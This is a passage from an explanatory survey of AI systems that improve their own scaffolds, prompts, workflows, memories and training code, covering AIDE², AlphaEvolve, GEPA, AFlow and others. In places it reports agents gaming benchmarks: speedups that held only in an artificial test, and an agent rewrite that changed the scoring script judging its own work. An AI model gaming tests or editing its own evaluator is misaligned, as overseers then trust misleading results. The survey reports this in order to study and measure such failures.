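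In another test, a transferred improver worked on ProofAutoGrader, a human-built grader. Because this grader already worked, the test avoided the format problem. The grader's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, a smaller gain than the jump from zero. Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't establish self-accelerating or unbounded improvement, which remains a long-term aim.

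### Weco's eight-day run

Weco AI announced AIDE² in July 2026. In its eight-day run, a fixed, human-built agent proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent, of which seven were kept. Two further runs with the same design also produced improvements, but kept only two and four rewrites.

The starting agent, AIDE0, always edits its highest-scoring solution and puts the full history of its attempts into most prompts. The final agent, AIDE85, named after the 85th step of the run, divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It favours strategies that have produced good solutions but also returns to ones it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy.

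AIDE85 also replaces the full history with a short summary. If at least 15% of its attempts contain bugs, the prompt also includes up to three recurring error messages. The typical prompt became seven times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Each run had a fixed budget, so shorter prompts could leave money for more attempts.

Srikanth and colleagues kept four benchmarks out of the run, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and a physics-based weather model. AIDE85, the latest version, matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. An earlier version, AIDE47, did better than AIDE85 on the machine-learning competitions and the weather model.

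The weather model is the most convincing of the four because nothing like it appeared in the run. AIDE47 and AIDE85 found the same kind of numerical change in all three attempts, while AIDE0 and the human-built agent found something comparable at most once. The agents also became less likely to find speedups that worked only in an artificial test. Srikanth and colleagues had them write faster code for graphics chips, then checked whether the code was still faster when used to train real models. Across 38 cases per agent, the rate of misleading results was 55% for AIDE0 (about 21 cases), 32% for AIDE85 (about 12) and 39% for the human-built agent.

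One rewrite fixed a scoring script that crashed if a single test case failed. The repair was sensible, but it also meant that a change to the agent could affect how the system scored its work.

### Was the improved agent a better improver?

Srikanth and colleagues used a separate "ignition test" to check whether AIDE² had produced a better improver, which none of these benchmarks measures. AIDE47 proposed the rewrites in three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent proposed them in three others. All six runs started with AIDE47 as the agent to improve, so only the improver differed.

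The average final scores were 0.780 with AIDE47 as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE47 got close to its final score in about 20 steps and the human-built agent in about 40, so AIDE47 may have been faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each improver had three runs and the results varied widely between runs. Weco's July announcement was also cautious. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports that Weco claimed only the first level on its own scale, which is sustained improvement against a fair human baseline. Weco did not claim the next level, "ignition", and said it was not near an intelligence explosion.

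The ignition test is also hard to pass because it compares AIDE47 with Weco's human-built agent rather than with AIDE0, the agent the run started from. AIDE47 could be much better than AIDE0 at improving agents and still only equal the human-built one. Testing AIDE0 in the same role would show whether the run had made its agents better at improving agents.

The improver-only transfer in *Hyperagents* comes closer to answering that question because it compares improvers from before and after self-improvement on the same agent. But imp@50 measures how well a fixed improver changes task agents, and recursive self-improvement also requires the improver to produce better improvers. A direct test would have an old and a new improver each modify the same third improver, then compare the imp@50 of the two resulting improvers.

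Showing acceleration would take a series of such comparisons, with the same model, tasks and budget each time. If successive improvers had imp@50 scores of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.22, each would be better than the last, but by a smaller amount, so progress would be slowing. Scores of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.34 would show progress speeding up, if the differences were larger than the noise. None of these studies reports such a series, which would take a lot of compute to produce because every point requires several complete searches.

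## Evolving the algorithms an AI system runs on

Self-editing agents such as the DGM edit their own scaffolds. Other systems run a similar loop of editing and testing on programs outside the agent, such as a method for packing circles or the rules that assign jobs to machines in a data centre. Most of these programs have little to do with AI, but some help to train or run language models. Improving those can make the next model cheaper or more capable, and that model can then take over writing the programs.

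### FunSearch

FunSearch, the earlier form of these systems, paired a frozen language model with a program that scores whatever the model writes (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

One example is the cap set problem, which concerns lists of $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The task is to find the largest collection of these lists in which no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two digits there are nine lists, and the largest such collection has four. With eight digits there are 6,561 lists and far too many collections to try one by one.

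The researchers wrote most of the program, which adds lists one at a time, always taking the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch evolved only the short function that sets the priorities, starting from one that rated every list the same. In each prompt, the model saw two earlier functions, the worse one first, and had to write the next in the series. FunSearch kept the working functions in several separate populations, called islands, so that one early success couldn't take over the search. From time to time it emptied the worst half of the islands and restarted each with a good function from a surviving island.

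After roughly a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a function that built 512 eight-digit lists, a larger collection than any known before. In a related search, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed in the winning program's code that it treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They used this symmetry to construct better solutions than the program's.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

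FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python at a time and needed tests that finished within about 20 minutes on one processor. Its successor at Google DeepMind, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe, can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language, with tests that run for hours on many chips. One cycle goes as follows:

1. A person supplies a complete program and puts marker comments around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The program can be very poor at first. Everything outside the markers stays fixed, including the function that computes the score.
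2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database to improve. It builds a prompt from that program, several other earlier programs, their scores and any background the person has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes an edit, giving the exact lines to replace and the new lines. In one illustration, the program trains an image classifier, and the edit doubles the number of blocks in the network from three to six. The first version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
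4. The scoring function runs the new program. It can start with easy tests and go on to harder ones only if the results are promising.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, where they can serve as parents or examples in later prompts. The database uses islands too, and tries to keep programs of different kinds as well as the best ones.

Novikov and colleagues tested the loop with parts removed. On a matrix multiplication problem, results got worse when they always gave the model the original program instead of evolved ones, left the background out of the prompt, or used only a small model. FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models, so AlphaEvolve's results depend more on the model's quality than FunSearch's did.

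### A new way to multiply matrices

Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications by the usual method. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve found this method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. In 15 edits, it changed how the program set its starting values, measured its errors and corrected them. The scoring function rounded every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number, to make sure the method was exact, not a close approximation.

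Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for larger grids, because the method also works when each entry is a block of numbers. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 allows five levels of blocks. The new method then needs $48^5$, or about 255 million multiplications, which is 10% fewer than the $49^5$, or about 282 million, that Strassen's needs. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they don't work on blocks.

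Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the gains were tiny. For example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. But a computer can check such an answer exactly, so there is little doubt that the improvements are real.

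### A scheduling rule for data centres

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a short rule for avoiding this waste. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The rule scores the machine

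$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The two fractions are smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 32 GB free, so both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 5 processors and 64 GB free, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.25 and the score is −4.56. Borg would favour A. On B, the job would leave 48 GB of memory with only one processor to use it.

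Google's engineers scored candidate rules in a simulator, tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then installed it everywhere. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because people can read and debug it. It is also fairly safe, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already determined can run the job.

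### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

AlphaEvolve contributed most directly to its own model by changing a kernel, a small program that performs one heavily used calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved new rules for choosing the size, scoring them by the kernel's running time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. This change did not use the new 48-step method.

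Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve half of the matrix shapes that engineers had used and kept the other half for testing. With AlphaEvolve's rules, the matrix multiplication kernel ran 23% faster on average than with rules written by experts, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

The two percentages differ so much because the kernel accounts for only a small part of the training run. If "23% faster" means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per hour, then

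$$\text{saving in the whole run} = \text{kernel's share of the run} \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right).$$

The bracket is 0.187, so a 1% saving implies that the kernel took about 0.01/0.187, or 5.3%, of the run. In a 100-day training run, the kernel would have taken 5.3 days before the change and 4.3 days after it, while the other 94.7 days stayed the same. This is a rough estimate because both published figures are rounded.

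Speeding up that kernel further would save little time. A second 23% speed-up would save only 0.8 days, and a kernel that took no time would save 4.3 days. To keep shortening the run, AlphaEvolve would have to find improvements in many other parts of it.

The change probably saved more engineering time than chip time. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning the kernel used to take several months of engineering and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks.

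AlphaEvolve also sped up one model's kernel for computing attention, a central step in running language models, by 32%. It removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, though the chip designers' ordinary software found the same saving at a later stage.

### What Google reported in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the announcement, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In it, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit so counterintuitive and efficient that it went straight into the new chips. It isn't clear whether this circuit is new or the one from 2025.

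Most of the other additions are to general computing. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for which data to drop when a cache fills up, which had previously taken people months. It reduced the extra writes to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%, and it suggested compiler changes that cut the storage space software needs by nearly 9%.

Outside companies have also used it on their own AI models. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, got a speedup of about four times in both training and running models that predict the forces between atoms. These gains are much larger than Gemini's 1%, perhaps because Google's engineers had already worked hard on Gemini's code. The service became generally available in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria,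 2025).

Google selected all of these successes, and the 2026 report doesn't include the number of failed attempts. It also has no newer figure for the saving in Gemini's training, so the 1% from 2025 remains the best public measure of how much AlphaEvolve has helped train its successors.

### How many programs a search has to try

The number of attempts matters most when each test takes a lot of computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to test a single program for about 100 computing hours. At that rate, testing FunSearch's million samples would take up to 100 million hours. AlphaEvolve usually needs thousands of samples, and testing 5,000 would take 500,000 hours.

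*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) presents an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that can get results after trying far fewer programs. Its main example is fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358. ShinkaEvolve beat that after trying about 150 programs.

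It makes better use of each attempt in three ways:

- It chooses parents much as the DGM does, favouring programs with high scores and few children. Always choosing the best program gave fast early progress that soon stalled, and always starting again from the first program did worst.
- It compares the code of each new program with that of earlier ones before running it. If the two are more than 95% similar by a numerical measure, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. The numerical comparison helped a lot, and the extra judge only slightly.
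- It draws on several language models and calls more often on those whose edits have raised the score. Large gains count for extra. A gain of 0.1 earns a credit of 0.11, but a gain of 0.5 earns 0.65, before the system rescales the credits.

The comparison with AlphaEvolve is loose because Lange and colleagues used different language models and already had AlphaEvolve's published record to aim at. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open system and includes a fairer test, in which it and ShinkaEvolve had the same budget. CodeEvolve did better than both ShinkaEvolve and a third open system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems. ShinkaEvolve's result with 150 attempts is therefore good evidence that a search can succeed with far fewer attempts, but not that ShinkaEvolve is the best system in general.

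### Evolving how a model learns

A faster kernel barely changes the trained model. ShinkaEvolve has also changed how models are trained, in this case models that contain many small networks called experts. A router sends each piece of text to a few of these experts. Routers tend to overuse some experts and neglect others, so developers add a penalty for uneven use.

Lange and colleagues had ShinkaEvolve improve a standard penalty. To score a candidate, they trained a small model with 64 experts and measured both its prediction errors and how unevenly it used the experts. Because each test meant training a model, they ran only 30 rounds. For each layer of the model, the best version adds a term proportional to

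$$s\sum_i \max(0,\ \tau - f_i).$$

Here $f_i$ is how often the router picks expert $i$, and $\tau$ is the minimum frequency, 0.1%. An expert above the minimum adds nothing. The factor $s$ runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and is larger when the router concentrates on a few experts. The old penalty could be low even when the router hardly used some experts.

The new penalty also had a consistent advantage in a model the search had not used, which was about five times larger, with 2.7 billion weights. This model is still small by current standards, but if the advantage held at full size, evolved code would make the next model better as well as cheaper.

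### Does this count as self-improvement?

The case for calling AlphaEvolve self-improving depends on the whole chain from one model to the next. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly, to include a model improving the training process and so making a better successor possible. AlphaEvolve fits this definition because Gemini wrote the tiling rules that shorten Gemini's training. Newer models then enter the loop, since AlphaEvolve's default model changes as new versions of Gemini come out (Google Cloud, *AlphaEvolve API reference*).

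The weak point in the chain is AlphaEvolve's effect on the next Gemini. Cutting training time by 1% makes a model slightly cheaper to train, but it improves the model only if Google spends the saved time on more training. Novikov and colleagues didn't measure whether AlphaEvolve's work made a later Gemini better, or whether that Gemini then found larger savings. They call the gains moderate and say improvements take months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

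Under the narrower definition, a self-improving system has to make a lasting change to itself, which AlphaEvolve mostly doesn't do. A search doesn't change its database, its rule for choosing parents or its method of testing. Gemini's weights also stay frozen during the search, and its successor gets its weights from a separate training run that people set up. As a partial exception, AlphaEvolve can evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts alongside the programs. Turning this off made the matrix multiplication results worse.

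People also make the main decisions. They choose the problem and write the scoring function, which can be hard work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. People also decide what to adopt. Chip designers checked the TPU circuit. Automatic tests had checked the faster attention code only on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that it was correct for every possible input.

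The narrower answer seems right for AlphaEvolve on its own. Google as a whole, with its engineers, chips and models, improves itself with AlphaEvolve's help, but engineers have long used computers to design faster computers. A model now does more of the work between generations. The case for calling this self-improvement would be much stronger if AlphaEvolve chose which parts of the training process to work on and its code went into the next run without a person approving it.

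## Evolving plans: prompts and workflows

AlphaEvolve got better results when it also evolved some of the instructions in its own prompts. Other systems mainly change prompt instructions. Some also change the agent's workflow, which is the order of steps and model calls it uses to carry out a task. When the online shop's bug-fixing agent decided to reproduce each bug first, it could make that change by adding a sentence to its prompt or a step to its control code.

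### Instructions for rewriting instructions

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolved a population of 50 sets of instructions. Each set has two task-prompts, which the model applies to a question one after the other, and a mutation-prompt, which gives the model directions for rewriting them. Promptbreeder picks two sets, scores each on 100 random training questions, and replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner. It chooses at random among nine kinds of edit. The two basic ones are

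$$P' = \text{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \text{LLM}(H + M),$$

where $P$ is a task-prompt, $M$ is a mutation-prompt and the plus sign joins two texts. $H$ is a fixed instruction to summarise and improve $M$. The second edit changes how Promptbreeder makes later edits, so this is a limited form of recursive self-improvement.

Google's PaLM 2-L, a model now long out of date, solved 83.9% of a set of school mathematics problems with the best evolved prompt, which was just the word "SOLUTION". It solved 80.2% with a rival method's prompt, which told it to take a deep breath and work step by step. On detecting hate speech, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line human-written prompt.

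Removing any of Promptbreeder's self-referential parts made results worse in nearly every test. But rewording the task in many ways at the start helped most, so the evidence that recursion helps is modest. Promptbreeder also can't change the order of steps.

### Learning from the reasons for failure

Promptbreeder's edits make little use of why a prompt failed. Its model couldn't interpret the scores when Fernando and colleagues included them. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses much more of what happens in a run. It tries a prompt on a few training tasks, then shows a language model the prompt, the logs, the scores and any explanation from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message. The model diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same few tasks, GEPA scores it on a separate set of selection tasks and adds it to a pool of prompts.

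One of the systems it improved answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. The evolved prompt included an instruction to look for what the first search had missed. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the whole region, the second search should name the region.

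GEPA chooses which prompt to rewrite by looking at each selection task separately. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has three prompts, and each score is the share of tests its fix passes:

| Prompt | Payment bug | Search bug | Login bug | Average | Chance of being rewritten next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.0** | **0.9** | 0.0 | 0.63 | 2/3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.9** | 0.40 | 1/3 |

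GEPA keeps A and C as possible parents because each is best on at least one task. A leads on two tasks, so it is twice as likely as C to be chosen. B has the highest average but leads on none, so GEPA never rewrites it. GEPA also skips a prompt that ties for best on one task if another prompt is at least as good on every task and better on some. *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains that skipping a prompt only affects the choice of parent, and every prompt stays in the pool. If the search ended now, GEPA would return B because it returns the prompt with the highest average.

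The example is extreme, because with many tasks the prompt with the best average usually scores highest on some of them. But GEPA's rule does seem to help. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, it raised the mean score by 12.4 points, while always rewriting the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. Across six benchmarks, GRPO raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2% to 48.9% using 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA raised it to 54.9% using about 3,900. GRPO did better on contest mathematics, scoring 38.0% to GEPA's 32.0%, so better instructions don't always replace training.

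GEPA helped much less in a recent test. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it with GPT-5.4 on simulated banking tasks and terminal tasks, using two scaffolds for each. The changes in average score ranged from −1.8 to +2.7 points, and none of the four was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. The difference in tasks may explain some of the gap from earlier results, but a stronger model in a good scaffold probably also has less to gain from better instructions.

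Evolved prompts are readable, but their effects can be hard to foresee. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the scoring so that GEPA searched for instructions that made a model fail without contradicting the task. It found a prompt containing trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score on contest mathematics from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

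### ADAS and its archive of designs

A prompt optimiser changes prompts but not the workflow. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a fixed outside agent write whole new agents in Python. The archive starts with known designs, such as one that drafts an answer and then criticises it. The outside agent reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes the code, then reviews the design twice to check that it is new. The system tests the design, lets the outside agent try up to five times to fix errors, and adds the result to the archive with its score.

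After 30 rounds with GPT-4 as the designer and GPT-3.5 inside the agents, the best mathematics agent scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best human design. In reading comprehension, the scores were 79.4 and 65.8. The gains on science and general knowledge questions were only three or four points, within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that a new workflow can prevent careless mistakes but can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

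Later work casts doubt on whether the designer benefits from seeing the full archive. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) repeated this kind of search on four benchmarks, varying what the designer could see. On new questions, the chosen agents averaged 52.2% when the designer saw every earlier design, 55.2% when it saw the best seven so far, and 55.9% when it saw only the seven starting designs, which made each attempt independent. The comparison used only three runs of each version.

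### Searching workflows as a tree

AFlow, described by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, organises earlier attempts as a tree instead of a list. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends more trials on promising branches and passes each result back up the tree. Every point in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow written as code, and every branch is one edit. The search goes as follows:

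1. **Start.** AFlow runs a blank workflow five times on a set of validation questions and keeps the questions whose scores vary most.
2. **Select.** It picks a workflow to edit from the best few so far and the blank one. Including the blank one means that it can always start again.
3. **Expand.** A language model sees the chosen workflow, the edits already tried on it and the logs of wrong answers. It then makes one change, such as adding a step or rewording a prompt.
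4. **Test.** AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the scores.
5. **Pass back.** It records on the parent whether the edit helped, so that the next attempt from that point can avoid a known mistake.

AFlow repeats steps 2 to 5 for up to 20 rounds and stops early if the top scores no longer rise. The chance of selecting workflow $i$ out of $n$ is

$$P(i) = 0.2\cdot\frac{1}{n} + 0.8\cdot\frac{e^{0.4(s_i-s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{0.4(s_j-s_{\max})}},$$

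where $s_i$ is its score and $s_{\max}$ is the highest score. If three workflows score 90, 88 and 80, in percentage points, their chances are 61%, 31% and 8%. The first term gives even the weakest workflow some chance.

In 2024, the workflows AFlow found raised GPT-4o mini's average over six benchmarks from 72.8% to 80.3%. The best human-designed workflow, which takes several answers and keeps the most consistent one, scored 76.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran ADAS with the same model, and its agents averaged 67.2%, worse than the model with no workflow. A search is fairly cheap on benchmarks like these. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* reports that one AFlow search with the recommended settings cost about $44.

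### Routines taken from past runs

AFlow needs questions with known answers before it can search. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) instead builds up procedures as an agent works. After each web task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, the agent extracts the parts of the run that could be useful again and replaces the details with placeholders. For example, an order for dry cat food becomes a routine for finding any product. The agent adds the routine to its prompt for later tasks. Each step in the routine includes a description of the page, the reasoning and the action.

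New routines can build on old ones. On a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name, then used those steps in a longer routine for finding a place's zip code. Most of the improvement came within about 40 tasks.

On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of common kinds of website, the agent completed 35.5% of tasks with GPT-4, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent without human-written routines and 33.0% for one with 14 routines written by experts. It also needed about two fewer steps per task than a baseline that read web pages in the same form. Many WebArena tasks share a template with others, which could make routines look more useful than they are. When Wang and colleagues kept only one task from each template, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks, compared with 20.5% for that baseline.

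The method has no trial stage, so if the judge mistakes a failed run for a success, the agent stores a bad routine and follows it later. The agent also learns nothing from runs that the judge correctly marks as failures, a limitation that *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

### Letting the model design the process

In all these systems, people designed the search. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) tested whether a strong model still needs a search designed by people. The model's task was to improve written instructions for another model or another copy of itself. In the open-ended version, the model decides when to inspect evidence, run a test, rewrite the instructions, return to an earlier version or stop. The goal, data, budget and evaluator stay fixed.

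They compared the open-ended version with GEPA and with SkillOpt, a pipeline that makes small edits in fixed stages and keeps only those that raise a validation score. With GPT-5.5 as the improver, the open-ended version won 12 of 14 comparisons, tied one and lost one. Some wins were tiny, including one by a single question out of 1,400. The largest came when GPT-5.5 improved its own instructions for advanced mathematics questions, raising its score from 38.7% to 68.5%. SkillOpt reached 50.0% and GEPA 40.3%.

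Testing revisions was important. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the mathematics instructions once without running any tests, the score fell below its starting level. The open-ended version was selective about what it tested. It typically used about a third of SkillOpt's budget for running the model that does the tasks, though it sometimes used more for its own reasoning.

The result reversed with a weaker improver. The table shows scores for Qwen3.5-4B as it followed instructions that different models had improved:

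| Improver | Mathematics, SkillOpt | Mathematics, open-ended | Search questions, SkillOpt | Search questions, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting instructions) | 30.6% | 30.6% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.6% | Could not run | 65.8% | Could not run |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.9% | 49.2% | 71.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 65.3% | 72.2% | 75.1% |

The smallest model couldn't produce a valid command without the pipeline. This fits Xu's experiment, in which the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna damaged its own scaffold when its edits had few constraints. Each score comes from one run, so the exact margins are uncertain, but the reversal appears on both benchmarks.

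Better pipelines may still help strong models. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues revised how a fixed pipeline chooses parents, diagnoses failures, makes edits and accepts them. With GPT-5.4, the revised pipeline beat four existing methods, including GEPA and Hyperagents, in all four settings. Its margin over the best of them was only 0.9 to 1.6 points, and the revisions drew on earlier runs with the same two benchmarks. On present evidence, a strong model does not need a prescribed search when it can measure its progress, but nobody has compared letting the model design freely with using this newer pipeline.

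### Where evolved plans break

An evolved plan can fit the questions used in the search too closely. When El and colleagues showed the designer the best earlier agents, its top agent for graduate-level science scored 33.8% on the search questions but only 28.5% on new ones. The best starting design did slightly better on the new questions, scoring 30.0%. AFlow's log records a smaller example, a round in which AFlow added a step to rephrase each mathematics problem, but the rephrasing focused too much on discounts and lowered accuracy.

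Extra steps can also make results worse. AFlow once added a reviewer that changed carefully worked answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell. In the *Beneath the Surface* experiments, one Hyperagents run raised the banking score from 27.4% to 32.6%. Applying only one group of that run's changes gave 34.4%, so the other changes seem to have lowered the score.

Even a step that helps may not be worth its price. Let $C_0$ be the cost of the search, $n$ the number of questions the agent will answer, $c$ its cost per question and $p$ its accuracy. The new design gives cheaper correct answers than an old one with cost $c'$ and accuracy $p'$ only if

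$$\frac{C_0 + nc}{np} < \frac{c'}{p'}.$$

Suppose the old design costs 1 cent per question and gets 60% right, and a $30 search finds one that costs 1.1 cents and gets 75% right. Measured by cost per correct answer, the search pays for itself after 20,000 questions. If the new design costs 1.3 cents per question, the search never pays for itself, because each correct answer costs more than before even without counting the $30.

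El and colleagues found that automated designs broke even on only two of four benchmarks, after about 15,000 questions. The break-even measure suits work where someone can easily discard wrong answers. Where mistakes have serious consequences, higher accuracy may justify the extra cost.

How well a plan works can also depend on the model it was made for. AFlow found one workflow with DeepSeek-V2.5 and another with GPT-4o mini. When GPT-4o mini ran them on short programming problems, the first scored 90.8% and the second 94.7%. The difference is only about five problems, but it put the DeepSeek workflow slightly below a standard human design. The ADAS agent that did best on visual puzzles with GPT-3.5 used an elaborate feedback system. With Claude Sonnet, it scored 38.7%, no better than simple self-criticism at 39.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 needed elaborate feedback because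 it judged its own answers poorly, whereas stronger models do better with a simpler process.

Prompts evolved for one model can still give another much of the benefit. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts evolved for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. These tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, and a plan that compensates for an old model's weakness may only slow down a newer one. It therefore makes sense to compare an evolved agent with a simple scaffold before relying on it with a new model.

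## Evolving knowledge: memories, notes and skills

An agent with a good workflow can still repeat past mistakes if its scaffold doesn't save what the agent learned. The scaffold can save facts, general lessons, and skills such as scripts or checklists.

Suppose a customer of the online shop reports that a $5 discount took only 5 cents off the bill. The bug-fixing agent finds that the code subtracted 5 from a price in cents, and writes its note that the shop stores prices in cents. The note is useful only if it is true, if the agent sees it when another payment bug comes in, and if the agent or a person corrects it when the shop's code changes.

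### Reflexion, Voyager and ExpeL

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote down what went wrong after a failed attempt, then read this before trying the same task again. The agent kept at most three of these reflections because models at the time could only take short prompts. The main test had 134 text-based household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. A simple rule ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same result, or took more than 30 actions.

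The agent completed 130 of the tasks over 12 rounds of retries. Its success rate was about 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that retried without reflections. A typical failure began when the agent acted as if it held an object it hadn't picked up. Reflecting on the whole attempt helped it find that early mistake.

Putting the lesson into words seems to help. On questions about Wikipedia articles, reflections raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the agent its last attempt. But in that test the agent was told after each attempt whether its answer was correct, which it often wouldn't know in ordinary use. The agent also used each reflection only on the task that produced it, so Reflexion is closer to revising an answer than to lasting self-improvement.

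*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that keeps what it learns for later tasks. It plays Minecraft by writing short programs and stores the ones that work in a library. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends the system, one part of Voyager proposes a task that suits the agent's surroundings and inventory, and another writes the code. A critic then checks whether the task succeeded. If it didn't, the agent tries again using the critic's feedback. New programs can call old ones, so a program for mining iron could use an earlier one for making a pickaxe. The library was also useful in a new Minecraft world, where rival methods struggled.

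ExpeL, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, carried written lessons from one task to another. It compared failed and successful attempts at training tasks to build a list of general rules. The model could add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down, and a rule that lost all its votes dropped off the list.

### Turning a finished task into a note

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a memory that is updated from its successes and failures as it works. After each task, a language model reads the log and judges whether the agent succeeded. It then writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation of what worked or, after a failure, how to avoid the mistake. The model is told to write lessons that don't depend on a particular website or request.

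The note about cents would be too specific for ReasoningBank. A more suitable item would be "Check which unit the code uses for money before changing a calculation." This would help in other shops and still apply if this shop switched to dollars, but the agent would have to look up the unit every time.

In one test, a user asked for the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked only at a list of recent orders and gave the wrong date. With ReasoningBank, it retrieved an earlier lesson, opened the full order history and found the correct date.

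Ouyang and colleagues compared this with two other kinds of memory on 684 WebArena tasks. One stored full logs of past runs, and the other, Agent Workflow Memory, stored routines from successful runs. All three found and added items in the same way, so they differed only in what they stored. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Model | No memory | Full logs | Workflows | ReasoningBank |
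|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.0% to 57.4%. In a separate check, it used only about 4% more text per task, because the agent needed fewer steps. All three models are well out of date, and a stronger model may already apply many of these general lessons.

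The evidence for learning from failures is weaker. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5% of the 187 shopping tasks with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures, a difference of only six tasks. Adding failed runs to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because a routine copied from a failed run can repeat the failure.

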